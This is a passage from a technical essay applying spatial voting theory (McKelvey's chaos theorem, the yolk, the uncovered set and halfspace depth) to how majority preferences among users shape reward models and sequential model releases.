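In high dimensions, even confirming that a response is unbeaten can be difficult. Martin and colleagues cite a proof that the problem is co-NP-complete. A single hyperplane with too many users on one side proves that a response can be beaten, but there is no comparably short proof that it can't, unless NP equals co-NP, which most researchers believe is false. Checking for opposed pairs is quick, so the difficult cases must be those where Plott's condition doesn't apply, such as when several users share the same favourite.

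All these results assume that people vote for whichever of two options they prefer, without considering what might happen next. Rubinstein (1980), in *Stability of Decision Systems under Majority Rule*, considers more cautious voters. In the three-user example, B prefers Q to P, but Q would then lose to R, which B likes less than P, so a cautious B would not vote for Q. Rubinstein proves that, under fairly general conditions, some option is always stable when voters are cautious in this way. People normally don't exercise this caution when making the comparisons used to train a reward model.

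### Symmetric populations

A majority winner survives if the population is symmetric around some point $c$, so that for every ideal point $a$ the opposite point $2c-a$ is equally common. Reflection through $c$ swaps the two sides of any hyperplane through it, so the sides have equal shares of the population and $c$ is unbeaten. A normal distribution in any number of dimensions is symmetric around its mean, even if users vary far more in one direction than another or their tastes on different dimensions are correlated.

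An equally weighted mixture of two normal distributions with the same covariance also has a majority winner, the midpoint between their centres, because reflection through that point swaps the two distributions. For example, if two camps of users are centred at (−3, 0) and (3, 0), with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, the winner is (0, 0), although only about 1% of users have an ideal point within one unit of it.

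There is a winner here only because the two camps have equal weights. With 51% of users in the left camp and 49% in the right, the median along the horizontal axis moves to −0.94. A winner at (−0.94, 0) would require a median of −0.47 along an axis at 60 degrees to the horizontal, but that median moves only to −0.07, so there is no winner.

Equal covariance is less important. Suppose the camps have equal weight again, but the right-hand one has a standard deviation of 2. The population is no longer symmetric around any point, yet (−1, 0) is unbeaten. It lies between the two centres, two standard deviations from each, so for any line through it, the share of one camp on one side equals the share of the other camp on the other side. This meets the condition on cones, which depends on the directions of users from $x$, not their distances. If the ratio between the two spreads varied with direction,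 the medians would generally not meet at one point.

### A representative ideal point

In these normal examples, $c$ wins and also determines the result of every majority vote, as the median user does on a line.

Suppose the ideal points have exactly one median in each direction, and that median is always the projection of the same point $c$. Let $y$ and $y'$ be two responses, with $y$ closer to $c$. The hyperplane halfway between them separates their supporters, and $c$ is on $y$'s side. At least half the users are on the parallel hyperplane through $c$ or on its far side from $y'$, and all of them prefer $y$. If exactly half the users preferred $y$, the halfway hyperplane would also be a median hyperplane, which contradicts the assumption that there is only one in each direction. So $y$ wins with more than half the votes.

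The majority therefore prefers whichever response is closer to $c$, and the reward

$$r(y) = -\lVert y-c\rVert^2$$

ranks the responses as majority votes do. The point $c$ acts as the ideal point of a representative user, who need not exist. When $y$ and $y'$ are equally far from $c$, the halfway hyperplane passes through $c$. In a continuous population that meets the condition on cones, its two sides are equal and the vote is a tie. The same is true of a finite population with one user at $c$ and the rest in opposed pairs. In both cases a single ideal-point reward reproduces the majority relation exactly, ties included.

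A Condorcet winner alone doesn't guarantee this. If two users are at $c$ and three others are spaced evenly around it, $c$ beats every rival. But the two users at $c$ are indifferent between responses equally far from it, so the other three decide between those responses, and their votes can form a majority cycle. The reward above gives every response in the cycle the same score. The problem doesn't arise if the responses are all at different distances from $c$.

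As on a line, the reward omits the size of each majority. For a normal population with mean $c$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the share of users who prefer $y$ to $y'$ is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\lVert y'-c\rVert^2-\lVert y-c\rVert^2}{2\sqrt{(y-y')^\top\Sigma\,(y-y')}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Suppose the standard deviation is 2 for detail and 1 for formality. The response at $c$ then wins about 60% of the votes against a response one unit more detailed, and about 69% against one that is one unit more formal. Users disagree more about detail, so the same difference in distance produces a smaller majority.

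A developer's users are a finite sample, which will almost never be exactly symmetric even if the distribution they come from is. Banks and colleagues note that, with probability one, a finite sample from a symmetric density in several dimensions has no unbeaten response, although Tovey's even-numbered populations in a plane are an exception. Large samples can still be close to symmetric, and a later section covers how much instability remains. But when no response is unbeaten, a series of majority votes can lead away from the centre altogether.

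## How far can a series of majority votes move the response?

If users judge by distance and no response is unbeaten, a series of majority votes can move the response from any point in the space to any other. The economist Gordon Tullock argued in 1967 that voting cycles would generally stay within a small area and so hardly mattered. According to Law & Liberty's *Federalist 10 and the Chaos Theorem, Part I*, he relied on an illustration rather than a systematic argument, and his article prompted the political scientist Richard McKelvey to take up the question. In *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (1976), McKelvey proved that cycles don't stay in a small area.

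**Theorem (McKelvey, 1976).** Suppose that users judge by distance, that every point in a space of two or more dimensions is feasible, and that every response loses to some other response. Then for any two responses $x$ and $y$ there is a finite series of responses, starting at $x$ and ending at $y$, in which each response beats the one before it.

The final response $y$ can be worse than $x$ for every user. Another series of votes leads from $y$ back to $x$, so any two responses belong to a common majority cycle.

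### The proof by reflection

*Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) and *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting* (Miller, 2014) derive the theorem from reflections in median lines. Suppose the space is a plane and the number of users is odd.

Let $x$ be a response, $M$ a median line that does not pass through it, and $x^*$ the mirror image of $x$ in $M$. Every response strictly between $x$ and $x^*$ beats $x$. For any such response $y$, the line halfway between $x$ and $y$ is parallel to $M$ and lies on $x$'s side of it, so all the users on $M$ or beyond it are closer to $y$. These users are a majority, because fewer than half the users are strictly on $x$'s side of $M$, and they vote for $y$. Users on $M$ are indifferent between $x$ and $x^*$, so $x^*$ itself may not beat $x$, but responses just short of it do.

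If no response is unbeaten, one of these reflections always leads outward. Feld and colleagues define "outward" using the *yolk*, the smallest circle that touches every median line (or, in higher dimensions, the smallest ball that touches every median hyperplane). Let $c$ be its centre and $r$ its radius. If $r$ were zero, every median line would pass through $c$, and $c$ would be unbeaten, so $r$ is positive. At least three median lines are tangent to the yolk and form a triangle around it, since otherwise a smaller circle would touch all the median lines.

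Let $s_1, s_2, s_3$ be the lengths of the triangle's sides, and let $h_1, h_2, h_3$ be the distances from $x$ to the three lines, counted as negative when $x$ is on the outer side of a line. Wherever $x$ is, $s_1h_1+s_2h_2+s_3h_3$ equals twice the triangle's area. At $c$ all three distances are $r$, so for every $x$

$$\frac{s_1h_1+s_2h_2+s_3h_3}{s_1+s_2+s_3} = r$$

An average can't be greater than all of its terms, so for at least one of the lines, $x$ is on the same side as $c$ and at a distance $h$ of at least $r$. Reflecting $x$ in that line increases its squared distance from $c$ by

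$$(h+r)^2-(h-r)^2 = 4rh \ge 4r^2$$

A proposal just short of the mirror image gains almost as much. Each vote can therefore add nearly $4r^2$ or more to the squared distance, and enough votes can move the response arbitrarily far from $c$.

The last step is to bring the response to its target, $y$. Let $d_y$ be the distance from $y$ to $c$, and continue outward until the response has reached some point $u$ whose distance $d_u$ from $c$ is more than $d_y+2r$. The line halfway between $u$ and $y$ then passes $c$ on $u$'s side, at a distance of

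$$\frac{d_u^2-d_y^2}{2\lVert u-y\rVert} \ge \frac{d_u-d_y}{2} > r$$

where the first inequality holds because $\lVert u-y\rVert$ is at most $d_u+d_y$. The median line parallel to this halfway line touches the yolk, so it is within $r$ of $c$ and must lie on $y$'s side. The users on the median line, together with those beyond it, are a majority for $y$. ∎

In $d$ dimensions, Feld and colleagues note, $d+1$ median hyperplanes tangent to the yolk take the place of the three lines.

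### A path for the three users

The three users from the previous section, with ideal points A = (4, 0), B = (0, 3) and C = (0, 0), have no unbeaten response. Their yolk is the circle inscribed in the triangle ABC, with centre (1, 1) and radius 1. Suppose the current response is at that centre, and someone proposes four replacements, each just short of a reflection in one side of the triangle.

| Vote | New response | Reflected in | In favour | Distance from A | From B | From C | From (1, 1) |
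|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 1) | | | 3.16 | 2.24 | 1.41 | 0 |
| 1 | (2.2, 2.6) | AB | A, B | 3.16 | 2.24 | 3.41 | 2.0 |
| 2 | (2.2, −2.6) | AC | A, C | 3.16 | 6.02 | 3.41 | 3.8 |
| 3 | (5.99, 2.46) | AB | A, B | 3.16 | 6.02 | 6.48 | 5.2 |
| 4 | (−5.99, 2.46) | BC | B, C | 10.29 | 6.02 | 6.48 | 7.1 |

Each proposal stops just short of the point where its supporters would be indifferent, by a gap too small to show in the rounded figures. The first, for example, could be at (2.1997, 2.5996). At exactly (2.2, 2.6), A and B would be indifferent, and C's single vote would defeat the proposal.

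Each vote moves the response very slightly closer to two users and much further from the third. The losing user is C in the first vote, B in the second, C in the third and A in the fourth. After the fourth vote, the response is further from every user than at the start. In a fifth vote between (−5.99, 2.46) and (1, 1), all three users would choose (1, 1), completing a cycle of five responses.

User A could exploit the same path. In a direct vote, A's favourite response, (4, 0), loses to (1, 1) because B and C both prefer (1, 1). But after the second vote, the current response is (2.2, −2.6), which is 6.02 from B. A's favourite is 5 from B, so B votes for it and it wins by two votes to one.

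### Preferences not based on distance

*General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) extended the result to much more general preferences. It requires that a continuous function represent each person's preferences and that no two people have identical preferences across any region of the space, however small. In a space with several dimensions, a series of majority votes can then generally lead from almost any point to almost any other. Cycles can stay within part of the space only if preferences satisfy extremely restrictive conditions at the boundary of that part.

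The condition that no two people have the same preferences excludes users who share an ideal point, such as unknown users whom a developer has placed at the average of the known ones. The 1976 theorem can still apply to these users if every response loses a majority vote to some other response, because the proof by reflection allows any number of users to share an ideal point.

The 1979 result also covers strong simple games. Under these voting rules, if a group of users can't win, the users outside it can win together. A rule that gives some users three votes each and others one qualifies if no division of the users can produce a tie. Unequal weights therefore don't prevent cycles from spreading, unless one user has enough votes to decide every outcome alone.

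When there is no Condorcet winner, one option is to choose from what political scientists call the top cycle, the set of responses that can each reach every other response through a chain of majority wins. McKelvey concluded that this excludes almost nothing, because under his conditions the top cycle generally contains virtually the whole space. Matthews recalls that democratic theorists had hoped it would be small.

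### Small steps and local cycles

Each of the four votes in the worked path moves the response across a median line in a single jump. Miller explains that McKelvey's result depends on such jumps. If the response had to move continuously from (1, 1) towards the line AB, users A and B would support the movement only until it reached the line.

Norman Schofield's 1978 theorem is about continuous movement of this kind. People often confuse it with McKelvey's, and the two share the name "McKelvey–Schofield chaos theorem". Schofield considered paths made of finitely many smooth stretches. On each stretch, the same majority must want the response to keep moving along the path at every moment. *Local cycling* occurs at $x$ if such paths lead from $x$ to every point in some neighbourhood of $x$ without leaving that neighbourhood. As Matthews states the theorem, this happens if, whichever way the response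 might move from $x$, and also if it stays there, some majority would prefer to move it in a different direction.

The three users' votes can form a very small local cycle. A and B prefer (1.03, 1.04) to (1, 1), B and C prefer (1, 1.04) to (1.03, 1.04), and A and C prefer (1, 1) to (1, 1.04). The three responses are within 0.05 of each other, and a triangle of the same shape one-thousandth of the size would also work. The triangle's sides also form a continuous path that satisfies Schofield's definition.

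Such loops exist around every point strictly inside the triangle ABC. But Miller notes that in a plane, continuous majority movement essentially can't leave the set of responses where any change that helps one user hurts another. For these users, that set is the triangle. So small continuous changes could move the response around inside the triangle but couldn't take it to (−5.99, 2.46).

A third dimension removes this protection. Matthews gives the example of three users whose ideal points form a triangle, with the current response above it. All three users want the response to move down, but they disagree about the direction. For any direction, two of them prefer another that leans further towards the side of the triangle joining their ideal points. Local cycling therefore occurs even at a response that everyone agrees could be better.

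Schofield showed that, for almost all smooth preferences, every region of the space, however small, contains points with local cycling. This holds in three or more dimensions if the number of voters is odd, and in four or more if it is even and greater than two. In a 1983 paper on generic instability, Schofield added that, with an odd number of voters in three dimensions, the space divides into a finite number of regions, and majority paths connect any two points in the same region. In four or more dimensions, there is only one such region. With an even number of voters, both thresholds are one dimension higher.

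Local cycles can survive small changes in preferences even when they are not typical. In *The Geometry of Voting*, Schofield (1983) found, for each voting rule under which nobody has a veto, a number of dimensions up to which local cycles are impossible. With one more dimension, some populations have local cycles and no unbeaten option, and this remains true after small changes in their preferences. The loop around (1, 1) is an example, because it survives any sufficiently small movement of the three ideal points.

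Banks (1995), in *Singularity theory and core existence in the spatial model*, showed that there was an error in Schofield and McKelvey's proof of how many dimensions it takes for unbeaten options to almost always disappear. Saari (1997), in *The generic existence of a core for q-rules*, explained that they had calculated the dimension for something other than the set of unbeaten options, and derived the exact thresholds.

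For simple majority rule, Saari's values agree with the earlier thresholds of two dimensions for an odd number of voters and three for an even number. His correction matters for some rules that require a much larger majority. Suppose a proposal needs 30 votes out of 35. McKelvey and Schofield's formula in *Structural Instability of the Core* implies that unbeaten options almost always disappear by 26 dimensions, but Saari shows that they can still exist in 26 dimensions and survive small changes in preferences.

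Saari had to treat distance preferences separately, because they are a special case for which a statement about almost all smooth preferences may not hold. For simple majority rule, however, the thresholds are the same. McKelvey's 1976 theorem does not depend on these calculations, because it assumes that no response is unbeaten.

### When an unbeaten response exists

If some response $x_0$ is unbeaten, majority votes can't move the current response further from it, because at least half the users prefer whichever of two responses is closer to $x_0$. This follows from the same reasoning as the earlier argument about a representative ideal point.

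With an odd number of users, a single vote can reach $x_0$ from anywhere. With an even number, $x_0$ may only tie with some other responses, so it is less obvious that votes can reach it. Bhattacharya and Ciardiello (September 2026) proved in *On accessibility of the core in mutidimensional spatial majority voting situations* that some finite series of majority votes leads from any feasible response to $x_0$.

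The theorem applies to an even number of users, at least four, who judge responses by their distance from an ideal point in two or more dimensions. The users' ideal points must all be different, with no three on a straight line. The feasible set must be convex. The response $x_0$ must lie in the interior of that set, be the only unbeaten response and not be any user's ideal point.

Four users at (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) meet these conditions, with $x_0$ at (0, 0). If the current response is (0.5, 0), a direct vote between it and (0, 0) ties two to two. But (0.25, 0.25) beats (0.5, 0) by three votes to one, and (0, 0) then beats (0.25, 0.25) by the same margin.

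The general proof again uses reflections. Under these conditions the users form opposed pairs, and the line through each pair passes through $x_0$. Any point between a response and its mirror image in one of these lines beats that response. Reflecting alternately in two of the lines moves the response around $x_0$ at a constant distance, and stopping slightly short each time produces a very tight spiral. The responses that $x_0$ fails to beat form separate regions that meet only at $x_0$. The series of votes must eventually pass from one of these regions to another, and it can stop in the gap between them at a response that $x_0$ beats.

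Bhattacharya and Ciardiello present this as a counterpart to McKelvey's theorem. Like that theorem, it shows only what is possible. Every successful vote leaves the response at least as close to $x_0$ as before, but a badly chosen series could make ever smaller improvements and never reach $x_0$.

### What an agenda setter would need

McKelvey's theorem shows that a path exists between any two responses, but not that votes will follow it. For that to happen, an agenda setter, as political scientists call this person, has to choose the right proposals in the right order. Feld and colleagues list what an all-powerful setter would need, and say that McKelvey recognised most of these conditions but didn't explore them.

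The setter has to know every voter's preferences. In a legislature that would take unusually good information, but a developer with a personalised reward model such as PAL already has an estimate of each user's ideal point. The estimates would have to be accurate, because a proposal will lose if a small error in a user's estimated position makes it overshoot a mirror image.

Voters must also act on tiny differences. In the first vote of the worked path, A and B gain almost nothing. Under the noisy choice model from the first section, with satisfaction measured by squared distance, A and B would pick the new response only about 50% of the time, and C would almost never pick it. In comparisons drawn equally from all three users, the new response would get about 33% of the choices, and a developer who looked only at that total would reject it. The nearest point on the line AB, (1.6, 1.8), would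 give A and B a clearer gain but still get only about 49% of the choices.

A third requirement is sincere voting, the earlier assumption that people ignore what may come next. Feld and colleagues point out that voters have no real alternative if the setter introduces each proposal only after the previous vote.

The setter also needs an unlimited supply of options. The theorem assumes a continuum of feasible points and sets no upper limit on the number of votes in the series, though the number is finite. If a model can produce only a few distinct answers to a prompt, those answers may still form a cycle, but votes are not guaranteed to lead from each one to every other.

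### Replacing a model one version at a time

A developer might test each new version of a model against the current one and switch whenever a majority of users prefers the new version. McKelvey was writing about votes in general, so applying the theorem to model releases is an inference. It fits this case closely, though, because the developer alone decides what to test, and users who compare two versions don't know what will be tested next, so they have every reason to choose sincerely.

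With such a rule, the order of comparisons can decide the outcome. Suppose the developer has three versions that behave like P, Q and R in the previous section, where Q beats P, R beats Q and P beats R. The version tested last wins, because the winner of any pair loses to the third. If P is the current version, testing Q and then R leaves users with R, while testing R and then Q leaves them with Q.

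A run of successful tests also doesn't show that the latest version is better than the first. In the worked example, a developer could truthfully report after each of the four updates that two-thirds of users preferred the new version to the one it replaced, even though every user would prefer the original to the final version. Comparing the final version with the original would expose the problem in this case. Parliamentary procedure often includes such a comparison by putting the status quo to the vote last.

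The developer need not intend any of this. Someone who sincerely believes that A's favourite is the best response could reach it in three tests, by way of (2.2, 2.6) and (2.2, −2.6), and might take the three majorities as confirmation. But proposals chosen without such a target are unlikely to follow such a contrived path. The number of votes needed to move the response far from the centre depends on the radius of the yolk. Relative to the spread of ideal points, this radius is usually much smaller for a large population than for three users.

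## How unstable is majority rule in a large population?

When a large population's ideal points lie fairly evenly around one centre, majority votes can move the response away from that centre only very slowly. When users form three separate clusters, majority rule can be almost as unstable for a million people as for three. McKelvey's theorem applies to both populations because it requires only that every response can be beaten by some other response in a majority vote.

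This all-or-nothing condition alarmed some political scientists, who concluded that "anything can happen" under majority rule. Fiorina and Shepsle (1980), in *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics*, replied that people usually exaggerate the contrast between equilibrium and disequilibrium. Later mathematical work supported this view. If users form perfectly opposed pairs, majority preference is an orderly ranking, but if one user then moves slightly, every response belongs to a cycle. Miller resolves this puzzling jump with the yolk, the smallest ball that touches every median hyperplane. Its radius $r$ measures how far a population is from having an unbeaten response, and it changes gradually.

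For the three users at A = (4, 0), B = (0, 3) and C = (0, 0), the yolk is the circle inscribed in the triangle ABC, with centre (1, 1) and radius 1. Every median line either runs along a side of the triangle or enters it through a corner. The circle touches both sides that meet at each corner, so any line that enters the triangle there crosses the circle. No smaller circle reaches all three sides.

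### How far a vote can move the response

Let $c$ be the centre of the yolk, and let $d_x$ and $d_y$ be the distances of two responses from it. The proof of McKelvey's theorem showed that the response closer to $c$ wins if the hyperplane halfway between the two passes $c$ at a distance greater than $r$. If the more distant response $y$ beats $x$, then

$$d_y^2 - d_x^2 \le 2r\,\lVert x-y\rVert$$

The distance between $x$ and $y$ is at most $d_x+d_y$. Substituting this and dividing gives $d_y \le d_x + 2r$, so one vote can move the response at most two yolk radii further from the centre, and $k$ votes can move it at most $2kr$. The four votes in the earlier worked path added 2.0, 1.8, 1.4 and 1.9 units, and each could have added at most 2. If the yolk's radius had been 0.1, moving the response that much further from the centre would have taken at least 36 votes.

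Feld and colleagues use such bounds to work out what an agenda setter can achieve. They find that moving the response inward takes very few votes, whatever the size of the yolk:

- From any response outside the yolk, one vote can bring the response inside it.
- From more than $2r$ away, one vote can reach the centre itself, and from more than $3r$ away, any point in the yolk.
- Two votes are enough to reach any response closer to the centre than the current one.

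Outward moves become harder as the response gets further from the centre. In a plane, ten yolk radii from the centre, a small step wins in about 47% of directions, all inward, and loses in another 47%, all outward. In the remaining 6%, roughly at right angles to the line to the centre, the result depends on exactly where the users are. A developer who tried small random changes and kept the ones that won would therefore drift inward.

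The longest outward moves jump across the yolk to the far side of the space, so limiting the size of each change rules them out. If no proposal may be more than $s$ from the current response, the inequality above shows that each vote adds at most $2rs$ to the squared distance from the centre. In an example from Feld and colleagues with $r=1$ and $s=6$, a response 10 units from the centre can move out only to 10.58, and one at 30 only to 30.20. Without the limit, the bounds would be 12 and 32. With a yolk of radius 0.1 and changes of at most 0.5, a developer would need more than 500 successful updates to move the response as far as the four votes did.

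If the final vote pits the new response against the original, the setter can move the outcome outward by at most $2r$, however many votes come before it.

### Covering

These limits apply when one setter controls the proposals. Researchers have also studied which responses could survive if several people made proposals or if voters looked ahead. Their main idea is the *uncovered set*, which Nicholas Miller introduced in 1980. Response $x$ *covers* response $y$ if $x$ beats $y$ and also beats everything that $y$ beats. The uncovered set contains every response that no other response covers.

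User A's favourite, (4, 0), is outside this set because (1, 1) covers it. Any response that beats (1, 1) must be within two units of it, and so is at most 4.24 from B and 3.41 from C. A's favourite is 5 from B and 4 from C, so B and C both prefer (1, 1), and every response that beats it, to A's favourite. Any path from (1, 1) to A's favourite therefore takes at least three votes, which is how many the earlier path took.

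An uncovered response either beats any given alternative or beats a third response that beats that alternative. If it did neither, the alternative would cover it (leaving ties aside). Some response is always uncovered, even when majority cycles run through the whole space. If there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only uncovered response.

McKelvey showed that the whole uncovered set lies within $4r$ of the yolk's centre, $c$. A response beats any other that is more than $2r$ farther from $c$, so $c$ beats any response $y$ that is more than $4r$ away. Every response that beats $c$ is within $2r$ of it, and therefore more than $2r$ closer to $c$ than $y$ is, so it beats $y$ too. Hence $c$ covers $y$, and $y$ is not in the uncovered set.

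*The Uncovered Set in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and colleagues, 1987) reduced the limit to $3.7r$ for an odd number of users in a plane. It also proved that no circle smaller than the yolk can enclose the uncovered set, so the two can only shrink together. With three users, a user's favourite is uncovered exactly when the triangle's angle at that point is at least 60 degrees. C's angle is 90 degrees, A's is 37 and B's is 53, so only C's favourite is uncovered. If the three users form an equilateral triangle, nothing in the triangle is covered.

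The uncovered set is usually smaller than the proven limit. In *In Search of the Uncovered Set*, Miller (2006) examined many populations by computer and found that the set's boundary generally lay 2 to 2.5 yolk radii from the centre, or about 3 when most users were on the outer edge of the group. Miller observed this pattern but did not prove it, and studied only two dimensions.

### Why different procedures lead to the same region

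In *Covering, Dominance, and Institution Free Properties of Social Change*, McKelvey (1983) proved that three different procedures have equilibrium outcomes in the uncovered set: competition between two candidates in a large electorate, cooperation in a small committee, and strategic voting in a legislature whose members build the agenda themselves.

Suppose one of two candidates plans to offer $y$, and $x$ covers $y$. Since $x$ defeats $y$ and every platform that $y$ defeats, the candidate has no reason to offer $y$ instead of $x$. The same reasoning would apply to two companies that each offered a single default and wanted the larger share of users.

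Strategic voting restricts the result because voters consider what each choice will lead to. Suppose the current response is $q$, and a setter announces a vote between $y$ and $q$, with the winner to face $z$. If $y$ beats $z$ and $z$ beats $q$, then choosing $q$ in the first round leads to $z$. A majority prefers $y$ to $z$, so $y$ wins even if it would lose to $q$ if there were no second round. But the setter can't get a result that $q$ covers, because no $z$ both loses to that result and beats $q$. Feld and colleagues point out that this keeps the result within $d_q+4r$ of the centre, where $d_q$ is the distance of the original response from the centre.

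A developer who tests one version after another does not fit any of these procedures. In that case, the number of votes that an outward path needs protects users, and that number depends on $r$.

### What happens as the population grows

Tovey (1990), in *The Almost Surely Shrinking Yolk*, largely settled when the yolk shrinks to a point as the sample grows. Suppose users' ideal points are drawn independently from a probability distribution. The distribution is *strictly centred* at a point $c$ if, for every hyperplane that does not pass through $c$, the side without $c$ contains less than half the probability. Normal distributions and uniform distributions on a ball or a cube meet this condition.

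**Theorem (Tovey).** If the distribution is strictly centred at $c$, then with probability one, the yolk's radius shrinks to zero and its centre converges to $c$ as the number of users grows.

The proof estimates how likely a median hyperplane is to lie far from $c$. If a hyperplane is at least some fixed distance from $c$, the share of the distribution beyond it is at most $\tfrac12-\lambda$, for some positive $\lambda$. It can be a median hyperplane of the sample only if about half of the $n$ users happen to fall beyond it, and the probability of that is roughly $e^{-2\lambda^2 n}$ or less. There are infinitely many hyperplanes, but Tovey uses linear programming to show that it is enough to check fewer than $(n+2d)^{d+1}$ of them in $d$ dimensions. The chance that any of them is a distant median hyperplane is then at most a constant times

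$$(n+2d)^{d+1}\,e^{-2\lambda^2 n}$$

The exponential term eventually outweighs the polynomial one, so the chance goes to zero. But the polynomial grows quickly with $d$, so in a space with dozens of dimensions the argument guarantees a small yolk only for much larger populations.

Even in a plane the guarantee is loose. For 600 users spread uniformly over a square with sides of length 1, Tovey's bound puts the probability of a radius above 0.2 at less than 0.000064, but for 100 users it is too weak to be useful. Simulations give much smaller yolks. Miller and Godfrey (2008), in *On the Size and Location of the Yolk in Spatial Voting Games*, collect results by David Koehler and Simon Hug for users spread uniformly over a square with sides of length 10:

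| Number of users | Average yolk radius |
|---|---|
| 25 | 0.66 |
| 51 | 0.52 |
| 75 | 0.44 |
| 701 to 1,001 | about 0.175 |
| 2,001 (one simulation) | about 0.10 |

For larger populations, Miller finds that the radius falls roughly with the square root of the number of users, so four times as many users halve it. Sample medians behave in the same way. If $f$ is the density of users at the median along some axis, the standard error of a sample median on that axis is about

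$$\frac{1}{2f\sqrt{n}}$$

The density of users near the middle matters as much as the total number of users. For a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the error is $1.25/\sqrt n$. The two equal camps from an earlier section are centred at (−3, 0) and (3, 0), each with a standard deviation of 1. Together they are strictly centred, but so few users are near the middle that the error along the horizontal axis is $113/\sqrt n$. For a million users, that is 0.11, compared with about 0.001 for the normal distribution.

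Majority rule can be highly unstable when a few hundred users are split into two camps. Miller gives an example that resembles the contemporary US House of Representatives, with 218 members clustered on the left and 217 on the right. Most median lines cross midway between the clusters, but at least one runs along the inner edge of the larger cluster. The yolk must touch every median line, including that one, so it is large and lies against the majority's side. If one member moved from the larger cluster to the smaller, the yolk would shift to the other side.

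Adding users doesn't always make majority rule stable. Tovey proves that for any continuous distribution in two or more dimensions, as the population grows, the yolk shrinks to zero only if the distribution is strictly centred. All the commonly used models of voters meet this condition, but Tovey thinks it too optimistic to conclude that instability is no longer a concern. Small committees make many real decisions, and data on the US Congress in the 1960s suggested a triangular arrangement.

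### Measuring the yolk

A developer with estimated ideal points could calculate the yolk's radius instead of assuming a distribution, but the usual shortcut, McKelvey's original method, can underestimate it. The method checks only the median hyperplanes that pass through at least as many users as the space has dimensions. Hu and Bailey (2024), in *On the Approximability of the Yolk in the Spatial Model of Voting*, show how large the error can be. With six users at (2, 0.01), (2, −0.01), (−2, 0.01), (−2, −0.01), (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the vertical lines through (1, 0) and (−1, 0) are both median lines, so the radius is at least 1. Each line passes through only one user, so the shortcut omits both and gives a radius of 0.01.

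With an odd number of users in a plane, the shortcut gives a radius at least half the true one. In three or more dimensions, the radius it gives can be an arbitrarily small fraction of the true one, whether the number of users is odd or even. The error disappears in large samples when there are few dimensions, but in a high-dimensional learned space, a small radius from the shortcut is weak evidence of stability.

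### One cloud and three clusters

Suppose there are two populations of a million users, and each user has an ideal point in a plane. The first population's ideal points come from a single normal distribution centred at (0, 0), with a standard deviation of 3 in every direction. The second population is divided equally among three normal clusters centred at (0, 4), (−3.46, −2) and (3.46, −2), each with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. Its overall standard deviation is also 3 on both axes, so the two populations are equally spread out.

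| | One cloud | Three clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Yolk radius | about 0.005 | about 1.33 |
| Limit of the uncovered set (3.7 radii from the centre) | about 0.02 | about 4.9 |
| Votes needed to get from the centre to a response 4 units away | at least 400 | at least 2 |
| Largest majority for any rival to the central response | about 50.1% | about 65% |
| Yolk radius with 100 million users | about 0.0005 | about 1.33 |

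The first radius is extrapolated from the simulation with 2,001 users by the square-root rule. The second follows from the medians. On the vertical axis, the two lower clusters are both centred at −2 and contain two-thirds of all users. The population median is therefore the point with three-quarters of those two clusters below it, which is −1.33. The yolk is centred at (0, 0) by symmetry, and no direction has a median further from that point, so the radius is 1.33.

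The three clusters also produce majority cycles with wide margins. The response (0.5, −0.87) beats (0.5, 0.87) with about 65% of the vote, because almost everyone in the two lower clusters prefers it. The response (−1, 0) beats (0.5, −0.87), and (0.5, 0.87) beats (−1, 0), both by the same margin. In the single cloud, these three responses are equally far from the centre, and each vote would usually be within about a tenth of a percentage point of a tie.

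The three clusters can differ in size. If they are compact and none contains half the users, any two form a majority, as any two of three users do. The yolk is then close to the circle inscribed in the triangle the clusters form. PAL with three prototypes and a linear map could produce such a population if most users put nearly all their weight on a single prototype.

How much a given radius matters depends on how small a difference users notice. Suppose users vote for a rival only if it is closer to them than the current response by more than a threshold $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is at least $r$, no majority will replace the response at the yolk's centre. This is because the users who are more than $r$ closer to a given rival than to the centre all lie beyond some hyperplane more than $r$ from the centre. The parallel median hyperplane is within $r$ of the centre, so those users can't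 be more than half the population. Tovey (2010), in *The instability of instability of centered distributions*, makes the broader point that the instability theorems no longer hold after slight and plausible changes to the model of how voters decide.

In the single cloud, where the ideal points have a standard deviation of 3, no other response would defeat the central one if users ignored differences in distance of up to 0.005. In the population with three clusters, they would have to ignore differences of up to 1.33, which is a third of the distance from the centre to the middle of a cluster.

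## Do larger majorities or several responses restore stability?

Both restore stability. A developer can keep a response until a rival wins a supermajority, such as two-thirds of users, though this protects whichever response is already in place. The developer can instead offer several responses and let each user choose their favorite, but this works only where users don't have to share a response.

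### The largest majority against a response

How large a majority can prefer a rival to $x$ depends on how deep $x$ lies among the ideal points. The *halfspace depth* of $x$, or Tukey depth, is the smallest share of ideal points on one side of any hyperplane through $x$, counting those on the hyperplane:

$$D(x)=\min_{\lVert v\rVert=1}\;\text{share of users with } v\cdot(a_i-x)\le 0$$

**Theorem.** If every point is feasible, the largest share of users who prefer some rival to $x$ is $1-D(x)$.

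*Proof.* This extends the proof of Davis, DeGroot and Hinich's test. The users who prefer a rival $y$ to $x$ all lie strictly on one side of a hyperplane through $x$. At least a fraction $D(x)$ of all users lie on the hyperplane or on its other side, so at most a fraction $1-D(x)$ prefer $y$.

Now take the hyperplane through $x$ with only $D(x)$ of the users on it or on one side. As before, a small enough step from $x$ towards the other side pleases everyone else. ∎

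(In an infinite population, rivals may only come arbitrarily close to this share.)

Users on the hyperplane through $x$ count towards its depth because a step at right angles to the hyperplane takes the response further from them. Take the three users at A = (4, 0), B = (0, 3) and C = (0, 0), with C's favourite as the current response. A line through (0, 0) can have A and B on one side and nobody on the other, with C on the line itself. Counting C gives a depth of 1/3, so the largest majority against the response is two-thirds. Leaving C out would give a depth of 0, as if C might vote against C's own favourite. Users equally far from $x$ and a rival abstain, but a rival slightly closer to $x$ in the same direction would win their votes too, so the largest majority is the same whether it is a share of all users or of votes cast.

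A response is unbeaten exactly when its depth is at least 1/2. The deepest responses are the *minimax majority points*, where the largest opposing majority is as small as possible. There can be many of them. For example, every response in the triangle ABC has a depth of 1/3, and every response outside it has a depth of 0. Depth is measured in votes, unlike the radius of the yolk, which is a distance.

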